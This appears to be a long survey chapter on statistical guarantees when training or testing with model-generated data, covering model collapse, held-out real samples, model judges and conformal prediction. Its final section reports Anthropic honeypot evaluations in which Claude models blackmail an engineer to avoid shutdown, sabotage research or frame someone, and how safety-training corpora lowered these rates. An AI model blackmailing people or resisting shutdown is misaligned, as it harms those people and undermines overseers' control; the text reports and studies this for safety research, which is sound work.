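Ignoring the origin of the data can invalidate a statistical guarantee. Suppose 90% of the examples are model-generated, and after 100 rounds an analyst computes a 95% confidence interval as if all of them were real. The analyst takes the variance to be 0.01 V when it is 0.78 V, so the interval is almost nine times too narrow. If the errors are normally distributed, the interval contains the true mean only about 18% of the time.

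Weighting all examples equally also gives a higher variance than necessary when α is high. With α = 1, an estimate from the first round alone has variance V, compared with 1.64 V for the equal average over all rounds. Amin and colleagues prove that giving extra weight to the first round still helps when α is slightly below 1. This requires knowing when each example arrived, but not whether a model produced it.

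### Why repeated error minimisation can stall

The estimated mean always improves eventually if some fresh data keep arriving, but a classifier may not. In the second setting that Amin and colleagues study, a perfect classifier exists, and the previous model supplies only labels, providing each one with probability α. The learner keeps all the data and, in every round, chooses the classifier that makes the fewest errors on them.

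Their counterexample needs only a threshold on a line. Inputs take the values −1, 0 and +1, and the middle value turns up once in n examples on average. Its true label is the same as that of +1. With n = 1,000 examples per round, failure unfolds like this:

1. With probability 37%, the first round contains no middle input. The learner has to guess where the threshold lies, and in the example it guesses wrong.
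2. In later rounds, each middle input gets a wrong label from the previous model with probability α, and a right one from the truth with probability 1 − α.
3. The learner follows the majority of the labels collected for that input. As long as wrong labels are ahead, the new model repeats the mistake and supplies more of them.

The lead of wrong over right labels is a random walk that steps up with probability α and down with probability 1 − α. If α is at most ½, the right labels are certain to overtake the wrong ones eventually. The learner then corrects itself, and its own labels are right from then on. If α is above ½, the walk drifts upwards, and the wrong labels stay ahead from the first step onwards with probability 2α − 1. For α = 0.75 this probability is 50%, so the learner stays wrong forever in at least 18% of runs, even though a quarter of the labels in every round are right.

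The overall error rate in those runs is 0.1%, but the classifier is wrong about the middle input every time. If that input were a rare species, the classifier would misname it permanently, and the failure would barely change the average error that a guarantee covers.

Other algorithms learn the right rule for any α below 1. One occasionally releases a classifier that assigns labels at random, and trains only on the labels from the round right after each such release. These labels are right with probability 1 − α/2, which is always more than half. With α = 0.9, 55% of them are right, which is enough given sufficient data. But the developer has to deploy a useless classifier each time, and the error bound shrinks only as t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

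The second algorithm compares each label with the previous model's prediction. If they differ, the label must have come from the truth, so the previous model was wrong about that input. If they agree, the source of the label is unknown. The learner collects these mistakes and learns which inputs the previous model gets wrong. In the threshold example, a single contradicting label for the middle input proves the mistake, no matter how many other labels for that input are wrong. The error bound shrinks like 1/√t, again up to logarithmic factors.

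This method requires access to the previous model and an estimate of α. It also assumes that the true labels are never mistaken, since otherwise a disagreement could be a human error. Amin and colleagues leave open the case where no classifier fits the truth perfectly. They also ignore how much computation the method needs, so their result shows that learning is possible but doesn't provide a method ready for large networks.

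### Diffusion models with fresh data

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, study diffusion models that receive a share f of fresh real data in every round, so f corresponds to 1 − α above. They measure the distance from the real distribution by the χ² divergence, the average over real data of (q/p − 1)², where q/p is how many times as likely an example is under the generator as under the real distribution. The total variation distance is at most half the square root of this divergence, so a divergence of 0.04 adds at most 10 percentage points to an error rate.

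Mixing in a fraction f of fresh data multiplies q/p − 1 by 1 − f everywhere, and so multiplies the divergence by (1 − f)². Training the next model then adds a new error. Khelifa and colleagues prove that, if the errors are small and have a finite sum, the divergence behaves like a discounted total in which an error from m rounds ago has weight (1 − f)^(2m). An error keeps 12% of its weight after ten rounds with 10% fresh data, and 6% after two rounds with 50%.

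The formula holds only up to constant factors and a bias term, so it shows how quickly errors fade but doesn't give a numerical guarantee. If every round adds at least some fixed amount of detectable error, the divergence keeps returning to a level above zero, so fresh data can limit the damage but can't eliminate it. In an experiment with a ten-dimensional mixture of normal distributions, the samples had spread far from the original after 20 generations with 10% fresh data. They kept their structure with 50% and remained stable with 90%.

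Developers normally stop the denoising just before the end, where the calculation becomes unstable. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that this early stop alone is enough to make successive generations of models drift away from the real distribution.

### Models that learn from one another

A training set may contain outputs from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw an arrow from one model to another whenever the second learns from the first. Real data sources and models that no longer change count as stable. A model that keeps learning collapses if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source, or if it learns, directly or through others, from a model that no such chain reaches.

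Suppose three companies' image generators train only on one another's outputs, while a fourth trains on 90% real photographs and 10% images from one of the three. All four models eventually collapse. The fourth model picks up only about 1% of the squared error of the model whose images it uses, but that error grows without limit, so even 1% of it becomes large. However, the theorem describes what happens after unlimited rounds, and with so much real data the fourth model's decline could take more rounds than anyone would run.

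Conversely, a model that never receives real data directly can remain sound if its suppliers do. A small change to the network can also cause collapse. In one example, a fixed model supplies several others, one of which also has real data. If the fixed model starts to learn from one of the models it supplies, every learning model in the network collapses, including the one with real data. A developer judging a generated dataset therefore has to know what its generator learned from, and what that generator's suppliers learned from. Wu, Zhou and Su prove their results for linear regression and, with large samples, for a wider class of statistical estimators, assuming that all the models are meant to learn the same distribution.

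### Losing variables before the model is fitted

A chain of models can also fail at variable selection, before anyone fits the final model. Analysts with thousands of variables, such as gene measurements, often keep only those most strongly related to the label. Zhang and Chen study this step when each generation of labels comes from a model of the previous one. In their simplest case, the variables are independent, the generated labels have no noise, and each generation's labels replace the last. The average signal is then multiplied by r/p each generation, where r is the number of examples and p the number of variables. With 500 examples and 1,000 variables, it halves each time and falls to about 0.1% of its original strength after ten generations.

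In the long run, the selection is no better than a random draw. If three of the 1,000 variables matter and the analyst keeps 100, the chance of keeping all three is about 0.1%. No later fitting method can use a discarded variable, even if it trains on perfect labels.

Accumulation helps as long as the pooled labels still rank the relevant variables above the others. When variables are correlated, generated labels can reverse that ranking, and more data then makes the wrong selection more likely. Zhang and Chen tested three selection methods on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements. Accumulation gave the lowest final prediction error with all three methods, and keeping half of the labels real also did better than replacement.

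### Which regime resembles practice

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that developers accumulate data rather than replace it. Meta trained its first Llama language model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, and these sets presumably contained growing amounts of both human and generated text. Accumulation describes training on web text better than replacement does, because old pages mostly remain available. New human writing also keeps arriving, and the generated text comes from many different models. The closest theoretical setting is therefore accumulation with fresh data and several interacting models.

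This makes a rapid decline in average performance unlikely, but we can't tell from token counts whether the generated share of new text is above or below ½. In Amin and colleagues' work, whether ordinary training keeps correcting its mistakes depends on which side of ½ that share is on. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. People also select and edit much of the generated text they publish, which may remove errors or make rare content even rarer.

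Replacement realistically describes narrower projects, in which a team regenerates its whole training set with its newest model and discards the old set. Keeping the original real data is usually easy, and it prevents most of the damage in the regression and language-model results.

### Why papers define collapse differently

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings of "model collapse" in the literature: test error that grows without limit, outputs that shrink to one or a few types, outputs that become uniform, and artefacts that grow stronger. They use the first. Wu, Zhou and Su instead divide a model's error by the error it would have after training on the same amount of real data, and call it collapse if this ratio grows without limit.

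The same chain can count as collapse under one of these definitions and not under another. When Amin and colleagues' learner receives only generated data after the first round, its variance levels off at 1.64 V, so its error is bounded and there is no collapse in the first sense. But 100 rounds of real data would have reduced the variance to 0.01 V. The ratio between the two is already above 160 and keeps growing, which would count as collapse in the second sense. The error floor of strong model collapse satisfies another definition.

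Xu and colleagues give an example in which the average outcome differs from the typical one. A chain re-estimates the variance of a normal distribution with known mean from n samples per round. The expected variance never changes, but the variance in almost every chain shrinks towards zero. After t rounds, the expected squared error of the estimate is ((1 + 2/n)^t − 1) times the square of the true variance, which grows without limit. With 100 samples per round, the typical variance after 1,000 rounds is below 0.01% of the original, yet the expected squared error is about 400 million times the square of the true variance because a few chains have enormous variances. Xu and colleagues add that language models may go through only a few rounds, so a limit after infinitely many rounds may not be the relevant measure.

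The useful definition depends on the guarantee. A claim about average error depends on whether the error stays bounded and how large the bound is. A claim about a rare species or a rare kind of request depends on whether the latest training data still contain enough examples of it. A chain of models can lose all of those examples while its average error hardly changes.

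## Recovering a guarantee with a small real sample

Every bound that extends a claim about generated data to real data contains a quantity that nobody can calculate without labelled real examples. A developer who has some of these examples can avoid relying on such a bound by keeping them out of training and testing the model on them directly.

### What a held-out real sample proves

However many generated images the conservation group tests its bird classifier on, the result is only about err_Q. With a random sample of 1,000 labelled field photographs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin for err_P, at 95% confidence, of

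√( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1,000) ) ≈ 0.039.

If the classifier gets 50 of the 1,000 photographs wrong, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that its error rate on real photographs is at most 5% + 3.9 points = 8.9%. The inequality has to hold for every possible error rate, so it is loose when errors are uncommon. An exact binomial calculation gives a limit of about 6.3%, the highest error rate at which 50 or fewer mistakes would still occur 5% of the time.

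The exact calculation is simplest when the sample contains no failures. If the true failure rate were p, 3,000 independent trials would all succeed with probability (1 − p)^3,000. This probability falls to 5% at p = 0.0998%, so 3,000 real trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

Neither calculation uses the training data. Once the classifier is fixed, each new photograph is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. The guarantee would be just as valid if the classifier had learned from wrong labels or from the tenth generation of a collapsing chain, although the measured error rate would probably be higher.

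### What makes the bound invalid

The sample must play no part in choosing the classifier. Suppose the group trains 20 classifiers, each with a true error rate of 5%, and reports the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the 1,000 photographs. If the classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, that classifier's measured error rate will typically be about 3.7%. The group can allow for this by replacing 0.05 with 0.05/20 in Hoeffding's formula, which widens the margin from 3.9 to 5.5 points. This works only if the group fixed the 20 candidates before seeing any results. A team that keeps adjusting its model in response to test scores needs a fresh sample. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, audit language models that judge the quality of workplace tasks. They treat every analysis of their test set as exploratory because they had inspected the results repeatedly. For the comparison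 whose criteria they had fixed in advance, they used a separate set.

Dependence between examples also weakens the guarantee. Field cameras often take bursts of nearly identical pictures. If 3,000 photographs come from 30 bursts, and the classifier gets each burst either entirely right or entirely wrong, they amount to only 30 independent trials. No failures in 30 trials gives an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate. For weaker dependence, survey statisticians divide the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (b − 1)r, where b is the number of examples in each cluster and r is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. With bursts of 100 and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 6, so 3,000 photographs give as much information as about 500 independent ones. Lyu and Thompson account for clustering by resampling whole tasks instead of single ratings when they compute their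 intervals.

The guarantee also covers only the distribution that supplied the sample. If 1% of next year's photographs come from a new habitat, the limit of 0.1% rises to about 1.1%, because the classifier could fail on every photograph from that habitat. Retraining the classifier ends the guarantee, because the sample was used to test the earlier version.

### What generated test sets are good for

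Generated test images can still help when real ones are scarce. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues tested 40 networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on Cityscapes, a collection of driving photographs. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw a scene that fits a given label map, then added words such as "snow" or "night" to the prompt. The existing label maps could therefore serve as the correct answers for the new images.

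The networks' scores on generated night scenes had a correlation of 0.85 with their scores on real night photographs, compared with 0.39 for scores on ordinary Cityscapes test images. For Indian streets, scores on the ordinary test images had the higher correlation (0.78, against 0.71 for generated images), although images from a larger generator reached 0.93. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable correlation.

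As in the earlier comparison of drone-vision models, this helps in choosing a network but not in stating how well it performs. Four of the networks scored 36.6, 45.0, 57.3 and 61.7 on real snow scenes, and 34.4, 40.7, 43.9 and 46.5 on generated ones. The order is the same, but the score on generated scenes is about 2 points lower for the weakest network and 15 points lower for the strongest.

### Prediction-powered inference

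In many projects, unlabelled real inputs are plentiful and only the human labels are expensive. The conservation group might have 100,000 unlabelled field photographs but be able to pay experts to check only 500. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the mean of a quantity Y from both kinds of data:

estimate = (average of f on N unlabelled inputs) − (average of f − Y on n labelled inputs),

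where f is a model's prediction of Y. Here Y is 1 if the bird classifier misnames a photograph and 0 if it doesn't, and f is a larger model's guess at Y.

Suppose the larger model flags 10.4% of the 100,000 photographs as misnamed. The classifier misnamed 50 of the 500 photographs that the experts checked. The larger model missed 4 of those 50 and wrongly flagged 6 others, so it overcounted by 2 in 500, or 0.4 points. The corrected estimate is 10.4 − 0.4 = 10.0%. The correction works however biased the larger model is, because both sets come from the same distribution, so the model overcounts at the same rate in both, on average.

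The standard error of the estimate is

√( Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N ).

With a 10% error rate, the variance of Y is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The larger model was wrong on 10 of the 500 photographs, so the variance of f − Y is about 0.02. The 500 expert labels alone give a standard error of √(0.09/500) = 0.013. Using the larger model as well reduces it to √(0.02/500 + 0.09/100,000) = 0.006 and narrows the 95% interval from ±2.6 points to ±1.3. Without the model, the group would need about 2,200 expert labels to get the same interval.

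If the predictions are poor, f − Y can vary more than Y does, and the method does worse than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) handles this by weighting the predictions, with a weight that can fall to zero when they are useless. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and a suitable weight never increases the variance.

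The unlabelled inputs must be real. If the group used generated images instead of the 100,000 photographs, the first average would be taken over Q, while the correction would still be estimated on P. The estimate would then be off by the difference between the share of generated images that the larger model flags and the share of real images it flags. *PERRY* (2025) develops a separate method for evaluating decision policies on generated data, because prediction-powered inference assumes that only the labels come from a model.

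*Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead uses the labelled sample to estimate how often a judge flags true cases and how often it flags false ones. In the example, the larger model flagged 92% of the misnamed photographs (46 of 50) and 1.33% of the others (6 of 450). At those rates, it would flag 10.4% overall only if the error rate were 10.0%, since (10.4 − 1.33)/(92 − 1.33) = 0.100. The method then tests a claim about the error rate while allowing for the uncertainty in both estimated rates.

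### How much a model judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on these savings for right-or-wrong scores. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, no unbiased method can make n human labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, no matter how many inputs the judge scores. In the bird example ρ is 0.89, so the 500 labels can be worth at most about 2,400. *No Free Lunch* (2025) likewise finds that the weighted method still relies heavily on the small labelled sample when model labels are unlimited.

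The judge in that example made a fifth as many mistakes as the classifier. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of labels needed. This limit often applies to new language models, because there may be no better model to judge them. If the judge's error rate is a fraction e of the evaluated model's, it can reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most 2/e.

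A judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge marks a random 90% of the answers as correct. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time, and its estimate of the model's accuracy is exactly right. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct, so just as many labels are needed as without the judge.

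Using a judge's verdicts without correction can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two newer models answer all of those correctly plus a further 5% and 10%. Their true accuracies are 85% and 90%, but scored against the judge's answers they get 95% and 90%, so the better model ranks second.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found savings below a factor of two in nearly all cases. The main exceptions were cases where strong models judged a much weaker one. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

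Lyu and Thompson's audit shows how small the gain can be. They compared 33 configurations of language-model judges with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. One judge's average score was only 0.12 points too high on a nine-point scale, but its share of acceptable answers was 17.3 percentage points too high. After recalibration, the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, so adding them to 500 human ratings could estimate the mean at most as precisely as about 546 human ratings alone. Each answer had only one human rating, and disagreement between workers probably accounts for much of the unexplained variance.

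More judges don't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models judge how pairs of sentences relate. When judgments were scored as right or wrong, the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. The panel's average estimated how human opinion divides on each item about as accurately as two to four human labels, and their extrapolation suggests that more judges would barely improve that estimate.

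### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It replaces a single predicted label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, the hit rate. The usual version works as follows, where α is the permitted miss rate:

1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits an input badly, such as one minus the classifier's probability for that label.
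2. Compute the score of the correct label for each of m real examples that played no part in training.
3. Round (1 − α)(m + 1) up to a whole number k, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 scores. It is therefore among the k lowest with probability at least k/(m + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds for any classifier, however it was trained.

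The guarantee is an average over both new inputs and possible calibration samples, so the hit rate from one small sample can fall well below the target. With 19 examples and a target of 95%, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores, and one sample in 20 gives a hit rate below about 85%.

With fewer than 19 real examples, the method can guarantee a 95% hit rate only by returning every label. For m = 15, step 3 gives 0.95 × 16 = 15.2, which rounds up to 16, but there are only 15 scores. Generated examples could supply the missing scores, but calibrating on them alone guarantees the hit rate only under Q.

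### Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference

Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, combine a few real examples with many generated ones in a way that limits the damage if the generated ones are bad. Their method, SPI, compares the ranks of m real scores and N generated scores in three steps:

1. For each rank j from 1 to m + 1, find a window of ranks among the generated scores. If real and generated scores had the same distribution, the j-th smallest of the m + 1 real scores, including the new one, would fall in this window with probability at least 1 − β.
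2. For a new input and a candidate label, compute the score and its rank among the real scores. If the score lies in the window for that rank, replace it with the nearest generated score at or below it. Otherwise replace it with the nearer end of the window.
3. Include the label if the replaced score is no higher than the k-th smallest generated score, where k is (1 − α)(N + 1) rounded up.

Let the window for rank j run from Lⱼ to Uⱼ. The worst-case theorem is

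(number of j with Uⱼ ≤ k)/(m + 1) ≤ hit rate ≤ (number of j with Lⱼ ≤ k)/(m + 1).

The guarantee requires the real examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. The generated scores must also have a continuous distribution. Q does not have to be similar to P, and a developer may even use the real examples to select the generated ones. For 15 real examples, 1,000 generated ones, α = 0.05 and β = 0.4, the hit rate is at least 15/16, or 93.75%.

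A second theorem gives a guarantee that improves as the two score distributions get closer. But its lower limit also subtracts β, so with β = 0.4 it guarantees only 55% even for perfect generated data. The worst-case theorem is therefore the useful one here.

With these settings, the formula that Bashari and colleagues use for fast computation sets the threshold to the highest of the 15 real scores or the 952nd smallest generated score, whichever is larger. The threshold is therefore never below the highest real score, and a new real score exceeds all 15 others with probability at most 1/16. Bad generated data can make the sets too large but can't lower the hit rate below 15/16.

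The researchers tested SPI on 30 ImageNet classes, with 15 real photographs and 1,000 Stable Diffusion images per class. Each cell in the table gives the hit rate on real photographs and the average number of labels per set. The last column uses ordinary conformal prediction with the highest of the 15 real scores as the threshold, which guarantees a 93.75% hit rate without any generated data.

| Class | Generated images only | SPI | 15 real photographs only |
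|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky | 56.7%, 2.3 labels | 94.1%, 4.2 labels | 94.1%, 4.0 labels |
| Admiral | 0.6%, 3.6 labels | 93.6%, 5.8 labels | 93.6%, 5.6 labels |
| Magpie | 93.6%, 1.9 labels | 95.7%, 3.1 labels | 93.5%, 3.0 labels |
| Lighter | 95.2%, 3.9 labels | 96.8%, 5.8 labels | 94.2%, 5.4 labels |

Calibrating on generated images alone can fail badly. In ImageNet, "admiral" is a butterfly, but both the generator and the classifier probably associated the word with naval officers, so the generated images seemed to fit the label perfectly and the real ones hardly at all.

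Bashari and colleagues compare SPI with ordinary conformal prediction at 95%, which has to return all 30 labels. The last column shows that nearly all of the fall from 30 labels to 4.2 for huskies comes from lowering the guarantee from 95% to 93.75%, rather than from the generated data. The generated images improve the hit rate when they resemble the real ones. For magpies, they raised the average hit rate by about two points and made it vary only a third as much between calibration samples, while the sets barely grew.

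### General Synthetic-Powered Inference

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other statistical methods, including hypothesis tests. Its procedure, GESPI, runs an existing method three times: on the real data at error level α, on the real data at a looser level α + ε, and on the real and generated data together at level α. The second run limits the error to α + ε, however poor the generated data are. For prediction sets, GESPI keeps a label if the set from the first run and at least one of the other two sets contain it.

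For a version without the first run, they prove that

expected loss ≤ α + min(ε, c × d),

where c is the largest possible loss. The distance d is the total variation distance between two distributions of the loss from the combined data. One uses the real and generated examples as they are. The other uses generated examples in place of all the real ones, including the new example on which the loss is measured. Good generated data bring the error close to α, and the worst possible data can't push it above α + ε. With all three runs, the result always lies between what the real data alone would give at α and at α + ε.

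A hypothesis test shows how ε weakens the guarantee. Suppose a buyer wants evidence that a failure rate is below 5% and accepts a 5% chance of approving a system that fails more often. With real data alone, this takes 59 trials without a failure. With ε = 5%, GESPI allows approval after 45 real trials without a failure, if the generated trials also support the claim. But the guarantee now limits the chance of a wrong approval only to 10%, and the 45 real trials would guarantee that on their own. Checking the generated trials as well lowers the actual risk if they resemble real use.

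In an experiment on protein structures, GESPI selected which parts of a predicted structure to withhold, with the target that large errors remain in at most 5% of each protein on average. With only ten real proteins, it withheld everything, because the method has to allow for the next protein being entirely wrong, which alone adds 1/11, or 9.1%, to the average. With 1,000 additional proteins whose structures and errors were estimated by models, and a guardrail of 10%, it withheld 85.6% of one difficult protein and left large errors in about 7%.

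The lower variability matters because a developer normally has only one calibration sample. For magpies, the guardrail alone had a hit rate as low as 60% in some repetitions, while GESPI stayed close to 95%. Bashari and colleagues suggest setting ε to a fraction of α, such as a fifth or a half, and first testing whether the errors on real and generated data differ significantly. With few real examples, this test will often miss a difference, so ε should be a loss of reliability the developer can accept.

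### How many real examples a claim needs

A developer can work out the size of the real sample before collecting it:

1. Write down the claim, including the population, the highest acceptable rate and the confidence.
2. For an ordinary error rate, decide on the margin t between the expected rate and the limit. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.5/t² examples, which is 600 for a margin of 5 points and 15,000 for 1 point. The exact binomial calculation needs fewer if errors are uncommon.
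3. For rare failures, choose a row of the table below. Fix the number of trials and of permitted failures in advance, because adding trials until the system passes would invalidate the confidence level.
4. Multiply by the design effect if the examples come in clusters.
5. If the claim covers each of several groups, collect a full sample for every group. A limit of 0.1% for each of 50 species, with 95% confidence in all 50 at once, takes about 6,900 failure-free photographs per species.
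6. Reduce the number of human labels for a model judge only by a gain measured on a pilot sample of real data.

| Failures permitted | Trials for a limit of 1% | Trials for 0.1% | Trials for 0.01% | Chance of passing if the true rate is a fifth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 | 75% |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 | 87% |
| 5 | 1,052 | 10,520 | 105,200 | 98% |

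As the last column shows, a system five times safer than the claim requires would still fail the smallest test almost half the time, which is a reason to collect more than the minimum.

A model judge is least helpful for rare failures. Suppose 0.1% of answers are harmful and the judge misses half of them. A sample of 500 human labels has a 78% chance of containing none of the missed cases, and the usual interval would then be far too narrow. People could instead check every answer the judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest. But if the judge flags 1% of answers, the other 99% could still contain failures, and limiting their failure rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 human labels with no failures among them.

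## Safety training on model-written conversations and documents

Measuring how often a model fails on a real sample doesn't lower that rate. To reduce harmful behaviour in language models, developers train them on a safety-training corpus of conversations, documents or scenarios that demonstrate or describe safe behaviour. Other models or earlier versions of the same model often write this corpus. In that case, the corpus comes from Q, P is the distribution of users and tasks in deployment, and an error is a harmful action instead of a wrong label.

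No theorem shows that behaviour learned on such a corpus carries over to P. The total variation bound would cover harmful actions too, but it requires an upper limit on the distance between the corpus and all future use, which nobody can supply. Density ratios don't help either, because no corpus covers every situation in which an agent (a model that acts through tools such as email or a code editor) could do harm. Researchers have to test whether the behaviour carries over by training a model on the corpus and evaluating it in different kinds of situations.

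### How developers make the corpus

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, makes its corpora. They start from a constitution, a written statement of how Claude should think and act. One corpus consists of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and Claude itself does most of the work:

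1. Claude reads the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worries the developers, such as taking extreme action to further its own interests. It lists the principles that bear on the problem.
2. For each principle, it invents scenarios. In one, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval.
3. It turns each scenario into a system prompt and a user's message, then rewrites them to remove things that real users rarely do, such as introducing themselves by name.
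4. It answers the message with extra instructions in the system prompt that encourage it to follow the constitution.
5. A fresh copy of Claude compares the answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites it to fit better.

The final answer in the power grid conversation suggests letting quick, reversible measures run automatically and keeping human approval for anything that could cause a serious outage. It gives no threshold.

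For some corpora, another model scores the results and discards the poor ones. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the answers that remain. This stage omits the extra instructions from step 4, so the model learns to answer as if they were present. Developers can also use the same prompts for reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones.

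Keeping the documents varied takes more effort. Claude lists about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, splits them into several thousand subtypes and drafts several documents of each. A fresh copy of Claude rewrites every draft, and a final step filters the documents by how well they agree with the constitution. Training on them works like pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

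### Anthropic's experiments with staged tests

Anthropic began this work because its Claude 4 models had failed honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. In the best known one, a model that is about to be shut down can blackmail the engineer responsible. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the safety training, which consisted mostly of chats without tools, while the honeypots had the model act as an agent. They argue that in these unfamiliar settings the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

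The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios like those in the test. They generated about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which an assistant with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means, and kept only those in which it refused. This training reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned behaviour across three honeypots (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to 15%. The gain was small, given that every example showed the right action in a very similar situation.

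They then regenerated the responses with extra instructions, for example to be open about uncertainty and oppose deception. The assistant still refused in every transcript they kept, but it was more likely to reason about its values and obligations. With the best instructions, the rate fell to about 3%.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
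| Scenarios like the test, kept if the assistant refused | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations matched a set 28 times their size, although they resemble the honeypots much less. In them, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. Most of the improvement came from the final rewrite of the answers. Without it, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no additional data. Leaving out the rewrite of the prompts gave a rate of 2%, which is within the margin of error.

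Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. The experiments support this, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasons. Rewritten answers may also be clearer, more detailed or more consistent, and any of these could help. The advice corpus was also designed with some knowledge of the test, because its first step used a summary of the behaviour that the honeypots measure. The team also compared many versions of its datasets on the same honeypots, so the best scores are probably too favourable, as with the 20 bird classifiers earlier.

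### Why a better score may not mean a safer model

Anthropic also uses a held-out automated assessment to test for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misaligned behaviour on this assessment. On an older version, the model trained on ethical advice did best overall among the experimental models.

A transcript in which the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival AI fits at least two rules: never harm others to reach a goal, or refuse when a story offers an obvious temptation to do so. A model that learns either rule will do well on the training data and on a test built the same way. The rules lead to different behaviour only in situations that look different from the training data, such as a long coding task in which the harmful shortcut is hard to notice. An answer that explains why sabotage is wrong may favour the broader rule because the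 same explanation applies in more situations, though nobody has shown that training works this way.

Suppose that scenarios like the honeypots make up 1% of the situations in which a model could do serious harm, and that the model misbehaves in 22% of these and in 5% of the rest. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is 5.17%. If training reduces the 22% to 1% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to 4.96%, while the rate on the honeypot test falls by a factor of 22. The test also becomes less useful as a warning, because a low rate there is no longer evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason.

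Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on honeypot-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on such scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

### Constitution documents and stories

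Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, followed by only a small amount of ordinary chat training. A large corpus that emphasized positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures come from one honeypot and a different starting point, so they can't be compared directly with the fall from 22% to 3%. A 19% rate is still far too high, and Anthropic uses the documents together with conversations and RL.

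The stories, many of which described ordinary but difficult conversations with users, were not about blackmail. They narrated the AI's thoughts and actions, such as how it stayed calm or set limits. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are unsure whether the stories' emphasis on good mental health matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have the same effect.

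A model could memorise a constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers compared models trained on different document sets and found that those that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully adopted the character the documents describe.

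The team next tested whether the effect would survive RL. They prepared four versions of a model the size of Claude Haiku. One had only generic fine-tuning, and the other three were trained on constitution documents before different kinds of fine-tuning. All four then went through RL in environments that target harmlessness. The models trained on documents kept their advantage, and their behaviour continued to improve. This RL rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents describe, so the result doesn't establish that the effect would survive training that rewards something else.

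More varied RL also helped. The researchers added tool descriptions and more complicated system prompts to chat environments with harmful requests, without changing the requests. The tools were of no use for the requests, but honeypot scores still improved slightly faster.

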